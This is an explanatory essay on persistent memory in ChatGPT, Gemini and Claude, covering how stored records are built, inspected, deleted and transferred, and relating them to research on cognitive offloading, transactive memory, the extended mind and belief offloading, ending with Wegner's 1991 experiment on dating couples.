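# Persistent memory in AI assistants and what users stop remembering for themselves

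## How AI assistants remember their users

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude now have persistent memory, which means they store information about their users and use it in later conversations. Users can explain their circumstances once instead of at the start of every chat. Before assistants had this feature, psychologists had studied whether people still remember facts that they rely on a partner, a work team or a computer file to keep.

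For example, a user might ask an assistant in February whether two medicines can be taken together, and type in the dose of each. In May they ask for help with a letter to their landlord and mention that the lease ends on 31 March. In November they turn down a job after spending an evening explaining their reasons to the assistant: the commute, a manager they had not warmed to, and a salary that was worth less once they counted the lost pension. The user did not think of any of this as record-keeping, but a year later some or all of it may be in a record they have never opened, and the assistant may draw on it when they ask about a cold remedy, a flat or another job.

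### From a remark to a changed answer

The language model inside an assistant keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls Claude without memory "stateless". Memory is extra software around the model, and a user's remark has to pass through several stages of that software before it can change an answer.

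The system must first determine whether to keep a remark. A user can tell it to do so by typing "remember this". Otherwise, the software chooses what to keep. In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the feature, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT stores the detail without being asked. Memory does not retain every detail of every conversation, according to OpenAI's FAQ, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

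The system stores what it keeps in one of two forms. Saved memories are short, self-contained notes about the user that the assistant writes during a conversation, such as "lease ends 31 March". Memory synthesis is a background process that builds a description of the user from many past conversations and revises it as new ones arrive. A remark may survive this process only in altered form. The lease date could become a line about a planned move, and an evening spent discussing a job offer could become a preference for short commutes.

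In a later conversation, the software selects part of the record and gives it to the model with the user's new question. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the user's history for every response. Besides using its stored memory, Claude can search past chats through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the text the model reads. This selection matters as much as the one made at the start. Even if the record contains the right dose, it doesn't help a user who asks about a cold remedy unless the software retrieves it.

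What an assistant remembers about a user can change its answers. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of its latest memory system, gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy so that the flash will set its exposure automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a long general checklist and advises that camera, housing and flash must all match. With memory, it starts from the photographer's own camera, housing and two kinds of flash, recommends one trigger by its product number, and adds that probably no single trigger will work with both kinds. ChatGPT may also use a remembered location or diet to word a web search, so memory can change the pages it finds as well as the reply it writes from them.

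OpenAI fairly objects that the general checklist leaves the photographer to do complicated compatibility checks alone, but those checks would also have prompted the photographer to look at the equipment. The personal answer opens by listing the equipment it is based on, so an owner who has since sold the camera can object at once. Other answers disclose less. When the parent in the earlier example asks for a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat without stating the fact behind the suggestion. A mistaken jellyfish is harmless, but an answer based on an unstated dose could be harmful if the dose is wrong.

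### Three generations of ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since it launched the feature, and OpenAI presents each version as a repair of the one before.

OpenAI released saved memories, ChatGPT's first memory system, in April 2024, after testing them with a small share of users that February. ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. By September 2024, free users also had the feature, and ChatGPT had begun to show a "Memory updated" notice from which users could open the full list and delete entries. OpenAI now compares this system to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Notes also stayed on the list after they were out of date, such as one about a July trip that was still there in October.

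In April 2025 ChatGPT began to use past chats as well as the saved list. This relied on the first version of "dreaming", OpenAI's name for memory synthesis, in which a background process reads the chat history and curates memories from it without a request from the user. Paying subscribers had it first, and free users received a lighter version in June 2025 that covered only recent conversations. The synthesis ran alongside the saved list, and OpenAI admits it was never good enough to work without it.

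The third version arrived on 4 June 2026, the same day Bonifacic (2026) reported on it in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. ChatGPT's memory now relies mainly on dreaming, and users can read the highlights of what it has produced on a summary page. Subscribers in the United States got the new version on the first day. OpenAI planned to bring it to free users over the following weeks, after cutting the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth. Some accounts can switch back to the old list, which is now a "legacy" option.

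Across these versions, the work of writing the record has shifted from the user towards the software. With saved memories, the user often dictated the note, and from September 2024 saw a notice when ChatGPT wrote one. With dreaming, the software writes and rewrites the record in the background. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that users can spot a wrong fact they once stated and delete it in seconds, whereas a wrong assumption made by the system is much harder to see and may affect every later answer. This is a columnist's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits OpenAI's description, in which the system also picks up preferences that users only imply. In OpenAI's mild example, someone who lives near San Francisco should get local suggestions. If a user spent an evening discussing doubts about a job, the same process might produce a line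 such as "avoids demanding roles", which the user never said and might dispute.

### What OpenAI counts as good memory

OpenAI tests its memory systems against three aims. The assistant should carry useful context forward, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. It should follow preferences and constraints, so a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. And it should stay current as time passes.

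OpenAI illustrates the last of these with the Singapore trip again. Before the trip, the record reads "You're going to Singapore in July". Afterwards, dreaming revises it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also shows what happens without this revision. A user back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT replies that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and lists prata shops and a 24-hour McDonald's. With the corrected record, it suggests a tavern and a pizzeria near the user's house.

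The Singapore example makes the system look a little more reliable than it is, because the date alone is enough to correct the record. The date is less help with the facts our user provided. If a doctor halves one of the doses in June and the user does not mention it, the software cannot infer the change from the date. On 1 April it can work out that the lease date has passed, but not whether the user renewed or moved out. Users would also notice the Singapore mistake, since they know where they are, whereas an old dose in a fluent answer looks just like a current one.

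Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own scores for ChatGPT's memory. Between the 2025 and 2026 systems, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. If the percentages are shares of test prompts that ChatGPT handled correctly, the 2026 system still failed on about one in six prompts that called for a remembered fact and one in four where the date mattered. The failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because OpenAI builds these prompts to need memory and most everyday questions may not. All three scores measure only the assistant, so they would be the same however much users remembered for themselves.

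### What the summary page shows and omits

The summary page is the main place where a ChatGPT user can inspect the synthesis. It gives an overview of topics such as work, hobbies and travel. The user can type a correction, highlight a passage and amend it, or tell ChatGPT which subjects to raise and when.

OpenAI says in its FAQ that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it does not display individually. A user who finds no mention of their lease in the summary therefore cannot conclude that ChatGPT has no access to its date. They can ask ChatGPT what it has stored about them, but then they are relying on ChatGPT's own account of its memory. A separate panel called Sources may appear under an answer and list the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. This is closer to what a careful user needs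 because it links a particular answer to a particular record, though OpenAI cautions that the panel may not show every factor. Researchers have had to use audits to find out what real users' records contain and how much of it those users recognise.

The controls do less than their labels might suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the underlying chat or file. "Delete and turn off memory" removes what the summary shows but keeps past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. To remove a single fact permanently, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it, then check for it in the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. This is hard for a user who has forgotten when they shared the fact.

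OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends saved memories for anything the user wants ChatGPT always to keep in mind, because ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats. This advice suits facts such as medication doses, but it depends on the user knowing, when typing, which remarks will matter in a year.

### Gemini and Claude in late 2026

Google brought memory to paying Gemini users in 2025 and began extending it to free users around the world in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* states that the setting is on by default in Canada. The default may differ in Europe, because Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on consent under EU and UK data protection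 law. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, both free and paying, and off for businesses until the account's owner turns it on. Many people will therefore have a record without having decided to start one.

The three companies treat the medicine doses differently. By default, Claude does not store information about topics such as health, religion, politics or ethnicity. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, it shows a notice, and the user can then choose to include such topics. Even if the user asks, it will not store a few kinds of information, such as financial account numbers and immigration status. With Gemini's memory on, Google may use sensitive information from the user's chats to personalise answers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from storing health details unless the user asked. Its current FAQ does not repeat that aim and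 says that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Claude's rule protects privacy the most, but a user who dismissed the one notice in February may believe a year later that Claude has their doses on file.

Each assistant also has a page where users can inspect what it remembers. Claude's settings list its memories as separate topics, which the user can open, edit or delete, and Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers is there. Gemini's equivalent, Memory summary, is newer. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts personal details under headings such as relationships, work and interests, and keeps a history of changes. Officially the page is for adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad. The history is useful because a record that software keeps revising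 is hard to check if only the latest version survives.

Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tried Gemini's summary page and found that it drew on connected apps as well as chats. Previously, users could only ask Gemini what it remembered, and the answers were inconsistent and incomplete. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the summary listed this in English, since these records are paraphrases. After Ellis asked for the cats to be removed, Gemini could no longer say how many there were, but it still recalled that Ellis had changed something in the summary about cats.

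Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude's older memory was a synthesis that the software refreshed every 24 hours. The current one saves individual topics during the conversation, so a deadline changed in one chat is already updated in the next. OpenAI switched from separate notes to a synthesis because notes go out of date and omit anything nobody thought to write down. But separate entries are easier for users to review and correct one at a time. To assess oversight, one would want to compare how well users catch errors under the two designs, but neither company has published such a comparison.

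Deletion rules also differ. To stop Gemini from using something from a past chat, the user deletes that chat. In Claude, deleting the chat leaves the memory entries in place, and the user has to remove them separately; under the older synthesis, deleting the conversation was enough. ChatGPT may require both steps and several more. Gemini also deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. This is good for privacy, but it removes the original wording that the user could have used to check a later summary.

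### Moving a record from one assistant to another

The personal context stored in an assistant gives people a reason to stay with it, and rivals have responded with ways to transfer that context. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for the user to paste into their old assistant. The prompt contains instructions to list every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, without summarising or omitting anything, and to confirm at the end that the list is complete. The user copies the reply into Claude, which extracts what it identifies as key information and stores it as separate entries.

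Google's *Make the switch* announced the same copy-and-paste route for Gemini. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can also download their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it as a compressed file of up to 5 gigabytes. Google saves the imported chats with the user's other activity and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. In April 2026 import was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* has since announced it for British users.

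Moving a record by copy and paste can lose information twice. The old assistant has to write out what it holds, and any assurance that the list is complete comes from that same assistant. The new assistant then selects what to keep. Anthropic says that import is experimental and does not always work, and that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. So the reasons for refusing the job have a fair chance of surviving the move, the lease is less likely to survive, and the doses probably will not unless the user has opted in to sensitive topics. Claude offers to tell the user what it has learned from the import, but the user can notice a gap only by remembering what should be there. The same is true when an outsider tampers with a record or a company loses one.

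### The user's side

Psychologists have terms for what happens to users' own memory when an assistant remembers things for them, and most of these terms are older than chatbots.

Cognitive offloading means reducing the mental work of a task by using an action or a tool outside the head, for example by writing a shopping list or telling an assistant when a lease ends. An external store is anything outside the head that holds information for later use, such as a notebook, a file or an assistant. Unaided recall is what a person can remember without the store. A user whose phone is dead when a pharmacist asks for their doses has to rely on unaided recall.

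Metamemory is a person's beliefs about how well they remember something or will remember it. These beliefs can be wrong, and people act on them. Someone who feels sure of a dose, for example, will not look it up. Transactive memory is a shared system in which people divide up what to remember and know who remembers what. In a household, one partner might keep track of the bills and the other of the birthdays, so neither has to remember both as long as each knows when to ask the other. An assistant seems well suited to such a system, provided the user knows what it has stored. Users can easily be mistaken about this because the summary page is partial, sensitive topics may or may not be in the record, and the synthesis changes by itself.

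Oversight capacity is a user's ability to notice and correct an assistant's wrong records or advice without depending on that assistant. It is broader than recall, since a user who has forgotten a medication dose still has it if they keep the pharmacy label and would think to look at it. They would have none if they checked the assistant's figure by asking the assistant again, however carefully.

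Three questions remain about the user who told the assistant about their medicines, their lease and the job they turned down. How much of this do they still remember a year later? What do they decide when the next job offer comes and the assistant's advice already draws on their reasons for refusing the last one? Would they notice a wrong dose in an answer, and would they check the label?

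## Theories of when handing over memory pays

Couples and colleagues relied on each other to remember things long before AI assistants existed. In 1985, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed a theory of how they do this. Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* quotes his summary of it: "You just have to remember who knows it."

### Who remembers what

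*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) compares partners who rely on each other's memory to a set of computers with separate memories. Each computer can use what the others hold if it keeps a short, current directory of what is stored where. Similarly, one partner can find the candles in a blackout if they know that the other partner knows where the candles are.

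In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, Wegner (1995) divides shared remembering into three processes. Directory updating means learning who knows what. Information allocation means assigning a new item to the person who should keep it. Retrieval coordination means planning how to find an item, given who is likely to have it. For example, both members of a couple know which of them deals with money. When a letter comes from the bank, that partner reads and files it, and the other later asks them what the mortgage rate is.

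Assistants are good at retrieval. The user doesn't have to work out whom to ask, and often doesn't have to ask at all, because the software adds stored facts to the conversation. But this means users can forget what they have told the assistant, whereas someone who relies on a partner to remember where the candles are must know that the partner knows, or they would never ask. For example, a user who has forgotten ever mentioning their medicine doses can still get advice on cold remedies that takes the doses into account. If the software one day fails to retrieve them, the user gets an ordinary answer and has no reason to think anything is missing. Users therefore need a directory of what the assistant has stored more to notice when a fact is missing than to find facts.

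Allocation works less well with an assistant. Between people, it often rests on an agreement. The partner who agrees to do the bills, for example, becomes the couple's source for anything financial. A user who types "remember this" comes close to making such an agreement, but most of the time the software selects what to keep without the user's agreement. Wegner and colleagues describe how, when a couple changes its habits without settling who does what, sometimes both partners store an item and sometimes neither does, because each expects the other to. With an assistant, a user's mistaken expectation is enough to leave an item unstored by either side. For example, a user might stop keeping track of their doses because the assistant seems to have stored them, when it never did.

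A redesign can have a similar effect, because what a user learned about the old version may no longer apply to the new one. Wegner and colleagues found in an experiment that dating couples remembered less when the researchers imposed a division of labour on them.

An assistant differs most from a human partner in the directory. According to Wegner and colleagues, people guess what a stranger knows from stereotypes, then pick up signs of expertise as they get to know the person. A partner who likes the zoo, for example, probably knows about animals. They also notice who heard a piece of news first, who spent longest on it and who heard it most recently. All of these cues suggest that an assistant has a record of the user's doses, even when it doesn't. People expect computers to keep what they type into them. The assistant's fluent answers to medical questions look like expertise, but general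 knowledge of a medicine is no evidence that this user's dose is on record. The user did tell it the dose in February, but the software may have left it out as sensitive or absorbed it into a vaguer summary. A partner who had listened to someone's doubts about a job for an evening would probably remember the gist a year later. An assistant might have every word, one line or nothing, and the user can't tell which from the conversation alone.

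*Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, a theoretical paper on work groups, proposes judging such systems by their accuracy, sharedness and validation. Roughly, accuracy means that members are right about who knows what, sharedness means that they have the same picture of the arrangement, and validation means that they do the part others expect of them. A user can improve accuracy by reading the summary page. Sharedness is harder, because none of the three companies describes its assistant as keeping track of what the user still knows. The assistant therefore can't warn users when they can no longer check it.

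Some researchers doubt that a machine can be a memory partner. In *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026) discuss Heersmink and Sutton's objection that information on the web flows mostly one way and that nobody negotiates with a website about who will remember what. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* takes a similar view, accepting that some groups of people work as distributed memory systems but finding little reason to think that internet use extends the mind. Wilson and colleagues reply that AI assistants could come closer to partnership, since users can talk to them, tell them what to keep and receive reminders from them, but they add that these tools may give the user no responsibility to remember anything in return. In a couple, each partner stays knowledgeable about something because the other depends on it, whereas nobody depends on an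 assistant's user in this way.

### Whether to ask and whether to believe the answer

A person who knows who holds a fact must still decide whether to ask or rely on their own memory. Arango-Muñoz (2013), in *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, calls this the selection problem. It arises only when the answer doesn't come to mind immediately. Once the person has an answer, they face the endorsement problem of whether to accept it. This applies to their own memories too. For example, someone may recall that Sydney is the capital of Australia but decide not to believe it.

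Arango-Muñoz thinks that people solve both problems largely by feeling. Someone asked "What is the capital of Spain?" may feel that they know before the word "Madrid" comes to mind, and this feeling prompts them to search their memory rather than look up the answer. By one estimate, the feeling arises in 300 to 500 milliseconds, sooner than retrieval. Once they have an answer, a feeling of confidence or doubt helps them accept or reject it. These feelings are fallible. For instance, people judge their memory more accurately when asked whether they are forgetting something than when asked whether they remember everything.

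An assistant with memory takes over much of the selection problem, since it often supplies a stored fact before the user has wondered whether to look it up. But it makes endorsement, the decision to accept an answer, harder. Sometimes the user sees only a recommendation and not the fact behind it. Even when the fact is visible, the user may have no reason to doubt it. Someone who half-remembers that the doctor changed a dose in June may feel that the figure in the answer looks wrong, even without knowing the right one. A user who left the dose entirely to the assistant has no other figure in mind, so a wrong one may feel just as acceptable as the right one. If Arango-Muñoz is right about the role of these feelings, a little unaided recall is useful even to people who never plan to answer from memory.

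Feeling certain is also different from having good grounds. Arango-Muñoz notes that a person can feel unsure of a justified belief or feel no doubt about an unjustified one. A user asking about a medicine would therefore do better to check the label, whether or not the assistant's answer feels right.

### The expected value of handing over a fact

*Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (Gilbert, 2024) models the choice between remembering something and offloading it as a trade-off between the value of remembering and the demands of each method. Holding something in short-term memory takes up limited space that could be used for something else. Setting a reminder takes a small physical action, but there is practically no limit to how many a person can set. Gilbert's simulations of this trade-off reproduce many experimental findings. The simulated person offloads more when there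 is more to remember, forgets some of what they have offloaded, and remembers other items better because of the space this frees. That last benefit shrinks when the reminders are unreliable.

A simplified form of this idea fits on one line. Let V be the worth of having a fact at the moment of need. Let r be the chance that the store supplies it correctly, and p the chance that the person's own memory does. Let c be the cost of using the store and k the cost of keeping the fact in the head. Offloading pays when

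rV − c > pV − k

Suppose knowing the date a lease ends is worth 100 points to the tenant. Relying on the assistant uses up 1 point and has a 90% chance of supplying the date, while relying on memory uses up 5 points and has a 60% chance. Offloading is then worth 89 points on average and remembering 55. These numbers are invented, but offloading is typically more reliable than memory in experiments on reminders. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* describes performance with offloading as usually very high or nearly perfect, and performance from memory as much less reliable.

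Automatic memory changes the cost of using the store. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* points out that the small effort of setting a reminder would add up to too much if people set one for every routine activity, so they have to be selective. When software takes the notes, c falls almost to zero, and the rule becomes

r > p − k/V

k/V is large for trivial facts and small for important ones. Suppose that k is 5, the user's own memory is right 90% of the time, and the store is right 60% of the time. For a fact worth 10 points, the store yields an average of 6 points, while the user's memory yields 4 after subtracting k. For a fact worth 100, the store yields 60 and the user's memory yields 85. An unreliable memory feature can therefore be good enough for restaurant preferences but not for the only copy of a dose.

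Users don't know r or p, so they have to act on their estimates. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, found that people learning word pairs saved the most difficult ones to a computer, which is sensible if those are the ones they would forget. But the review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* reports that people tend to use reminders more than is optimal. Users have even less evidence for estimating r for an assistant. OpenAI's score for factual recall is an average, so it is a poor guide to whether one particular dose is right.

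A more serious weakness of the rule is that it treats all failures alike. A user who gets nothing from the store knows the fact is missing, but one who gets an old dose may take it, and the resulting loss can be much greater than V. Gilbert's model also predicts that people will preferentially offload high-value items. The rule implies the same when the store is more reliable than the user's memory, because the benefit of offloading grows with V. The facts that people have most reason to store therefore include some of those for which a wrong entry would do the most damage. A careful user could both store the dose and remember it, but this takes the effort of both, and the second copy is useful mainly for checking the first.

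### Errors that nobody notices

The usefulness of this comparison depends on how often the store is wrong. Suppose a store holds N facts about a user, a share e of them are wrong, and the user has a chance d of noticing each wrong one. On average, the user will miss N × e × (1 − d) errors. The figures below are invented to show how the terms interact.

| Facts stored | Share wrong | Wrong facts | Chance of noticing each | Surviving errors |
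|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4% | 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 4% | 8 | 20% | 6.4 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 800 | 1% | 8 | 20% | 6.4 |

If an assistant stores 200 facts and 4% are wrong, a user who goes from noticing 80% of the errors to noticing 20% misses four times as many. Cutting the error rate to 1% brings the number of missed errors back to its original level. A more accurate store can therefore make up for a user who checks less, and someone who has forgotten most of what they told a very accurate assistant may be no worse off than someone who closely checks an inaccurate one. But this advantage can disappear if the store also records more. With 800 facts and a 1% error rate, an inattentive user misses as many errors as with 200 facts and a 4% error rate.

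The formula also treats e and d as independent, which they may not be. Users who rarely see errors have little reason to keep looking for them. Improvements to the store may also remove the obvious errors first, such as the takeaway in Singapore, and leave those that are harder to spot, such as an old dose. If so, d falls as e falls, and the gain is smaller than the table implies.

Surviving errors also differ in the harm they do. Suppose that 190 of the 200 facts are minor, and an unnoticed error in one does 1 point of harm, while the other ten concern things like doses and allergies, and an unnoticed error in one does 100. If each fact has a 1% chance of being wrong and the user has a 20% chance of noticing an error, the expected harm is 1.52 points from the minor facts and 8 from the serious ones, or 9.52 in total. If the user learns the ten serious facts well enough to catch 90% of errors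 in them, the total falls to 2.52. Learning the 190 minor facts equally well instead would take much more work and reduce the total only to 8.19.

A fact belongs among the ten if a mistake would be harmful and the user has no other way of noticing it. The case is stronger if the fact can change without the assistant being updated. The medicine doses qualify because a mistake could be harmful and the doses can change, although a user who keeps the pharmacy label may only need to remember that the dose changed and that the label has the new figure. A tenant with a signed copy of the lease can get by with knowing roughly when it ends and where the copy is. The user can safely leave the toddler's love of jellyfish to ChatGPT, since a mistake about it would do little harm.

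### Otto's notebook

These calculations treat the user and the store as separate. Some philosophers argue that a store can be part of the user's mind, in which case losing unaided recall might not be a loss. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) introduces this argument with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button. Rotating it in the imagination takes about a second. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

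Clark and Chalmers then extend the claim to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They reject the view that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, because it adds a needless step, like explaining Inga's trip by her beliefs about her own memory.

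*The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes four conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for counting a notebook as part of its user's mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he endorsed it at some point in the past. The post treats all four as necessary, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that past endorsement is required than they are about the others.

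AI assistants meet these conditions unevenly. Wilson and colleagues think that assistants may increasingly satisfy all four as they become more accurate and people carry them in phones and glasses. Saved memories that a user dictated meet the conditions well. A line that memory synthesis inferred, such as "avoids demanding roles", fails the past endorsement condition because the user never said it and may never have seen it. Wilson and colleagues add that when an AI remembers for the user without the user acting, this looks less like extended memory and more like potentially harmful offloading.

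Automatic endorsement matters most for oversight. Otto does not question whether to trust his notebook, just as Inga does not question her memory of the address. Arango-Muñoz accordingly says that the selection and endorsement problems don't arise for a truly extended mind, and regards most external aids as supports for memory rather than parts of it. The more completely a store becomes part of someone's mind, the less likely they are to catch its mistakes before acting on them. In the surviving-errors formula, automatic endorsement puts d close to zero, at least until an error has consequences. In Clark and Chalmers's own example, Twin Otto once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so on their account he now believes that the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there.

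The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that external stores sit in a space shared with other people. Someone else can alter Otto's notebook or add a false entry, so it makes sense for people to be more guarded about what they read than about what they remember. Clark and Chalmers reply to a related worry, that tools can break or go missing, by pointing out that brains fail too, for example in sleep or drunkenness. This answers the worry about loss better than the one about tampering, since Otto would know if his notebook were missing but might not know that an entry had changed. Suggestion can give someone a false memory too, but an outsider can't change 53rd to 51st in Inga's memory as directly as in Otto's notebook.

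Assistants make Sterelny's objection stronger. Otto might recognise a stranger's handwriting in his notebook, but an entry in an assistant's record looks the same whoever or whatever wrote it. Gemini's history of changes helps somewhat. Memory synthesis also rewrites the record routinely, so an alteration need not be hostile. In experiments where researchers altered a file that participants had saved, many did not notice.

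Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and other resources as part of basic human nature. On this view, judging a user by what they can recall with the phone switched off would be as unfair as judging Otto without his notebook. That is a good reason not to treat every drop in unaided recall as damage. But even if the person and the assistant form one system, that system still needs a way to find a wrong dose in its record without relying on the same record.

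### Records that nobody meant to make

Traditional accounts of external memory require a person to record something intentionally, as Otto does in his notebook, and be able to get at it later. Feng and Liu (2025) argue in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era* that with personalised AI, external memory can instead consist of what the software constructs about the user's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that the commute is too long or hoping for a better salary. To support this, they compiled a dataset that includes five years of continuous audio recordings, and they report that AI systems could reconstruct a person's attitudes from such material.

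People left unintended records before AI, such as those in bank statements and phone bills. More recently, software has begun to turn these records into statements about what a person thinks and use those statements when answering that person. The person may not hold the attitude that a system infers from recordings. For example, someone may complain about a manager all evening and feel differently in the morning.

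A person who writes a note usually knows that they wrote it, so recording on purpose also updates their directory, which automatic recording does not do. When software takes notes on its own, it saves people effort that the expected-value rule counts only as a drawback, but that effort was also how they learned what their notes contained.

### Offloading a belief

The reasons for refusing a job are harder to deal with than a dose or a date, because they are partly judgements. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) distinguish ordinary cognitive offloading from belief offloading, in which a person relies on something outside themselves to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set three conditions for belief offloading: the person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of what the AI told them, reasons from it or acts on it, and is still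 guided by it later in other situations.

In one example from Guingrich and colleagues, someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. Help with the wording is cognitive offloading. But suppose the chatbot adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate, and the user starts an argument on that basis, then treats the partner as someone who doesn't respect them. The user has then offloaded a belief, possibly without intending to. Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person has the AI collect the arguments but makes the decision themselves.

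The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests. Guingrich and colleagues say that all three conditions must hold, but they allow that belief offloading can begin before the belief has become lasting, and they treat it as a matter of degree. A friend's advice could also satisfy all three conditions. They answer that an AI generates and frames a claim in a way the user would not have reached alone, whereas human testimony passes on a belief that someone already holds. But a persuasive friend can also frame a situation in a new way, so this doesn't separate the two cases cleanly.

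Guingrich and colleagues argue that an assistant with persistent memory bases its answers partly on earlier conversations, which makes them more likely to agree with beliefs the user has already expressed. People also tend to look for information that confirms what they think, and the two tendencies together could entrench a belief. The researchers offer no experiment to show how often this happens.

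The user who turned down the job shows how this might work. On that November evening, the assistant remarks that the manager sounds controlling. The user had said only that they hadn't warmed to the manager, but the description seems apt and helps them decide to refuse. Memory synthesis then records that the user avoids controlling managers. When another offer arrives a year later, the assistant raises concerns about the new manager's style, and the user takes this as a reminder of their own preference. The assistant has returned its own suggestion to the user as something they believe, without ever storing a false fact as Twin Otto did.

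This is harder to check than a dose, which is printed on a label. To check what they thought of the manager, the user has to rely on memories or notes from before they talked to the assistant. A few dated lines in their own words would let them see which reasons for refusing were their own, though the lines would not prove that those reasons were good.

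## Experiments on couples and teams

If partners share a memory system, two people who know each other well should remember more between them than two strangers. In 1991 Wegner and colleagues tested this on 59 couples recruited with posters on a university campus in Texas. The couples had been dating exclusively for at least three months, and about four in five did not live together.

### Dating couples and someone else's plan

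The researchers kept some couples together and split up the others, pairing each person with someone of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair then silently studied 64 sentences, such as "Yeasts reproduce by budding", on a stack of cards, turning one every 30 seconds. Each sentence belonged to one of seven topics: science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology. It also had an underlined word or phrase to remember. Some pairs got no guidance on how to divide the work. For the others, the experimenter assigned the topics, for example by telling one person to act as the expert on food and television and the other to cover the rest.

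Everyone expected to take the test with their partner, but after the participants had spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the researchers separated them. Each person then wrote down what they could remember. An item counted towards the pair's score if either partner remembered it.

| Average items recalled per pair | No topics assigned | Topics assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
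| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Without assigned topics, the real couples remembered about four more items than the strangers. With assigned topics, the couples remembered about six fewer items than the strangers, and nearly eight fewer than couples without assigned topics. The strangers remembered slightly more with assigned topics than without, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The evidence for the four-item advantage is weak. It reached the usual 5% threshold only on a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the direction the researchers did not expect. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about .10. The evidence for the drop under an imposed plan is much stronger (p < .001). The paper also gives a second pair of averages for the strangers, 25.43 without a plan and 30.78 with one, but the difference is in the same direction as in the first pair.

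The couples had something like a directory. Wegner and colleagues asked both partners which of them knew more about each topic, and they agreed on an average of 5.52 of the seven topics. Strangers, who could only compare themselves with a typical person of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.04, while guessing would give 3.5.

Wegner and colleagues think the plan hurt real couples because it clashed with an arrangement they already had. Each person remembered fewer items, 13.66 instead of 18.90. The plan did not simply unsettle the couples, since they did as well as the strangers on the jigsaw, and it did not make both partners learn the same items. In a breakdown by topic, people in real couples did clearly worse than people paired with strangers only on items in a topic that they considered their own and that the experimenter had also assigned to them. They recalled 17% of these, against 28%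 for people paired with strangers. For example, someone who normally remembered the psychology for both partners did it badly when told to. Perhaps spelling out a tacit role makes people unsure of it or overconfident, or spoils it as analysing a tennis stroke spoils the stroke. The breakdown rests on only 21 pairs with complete data, and the researchers call it preliminary.

The couples' advantage over strangers appeared in the items that both partners remembered as well as in those that only one did. This doesn't fit well with the theory, because couples who do better by splitting the work should duplicate each other less than strangers do.

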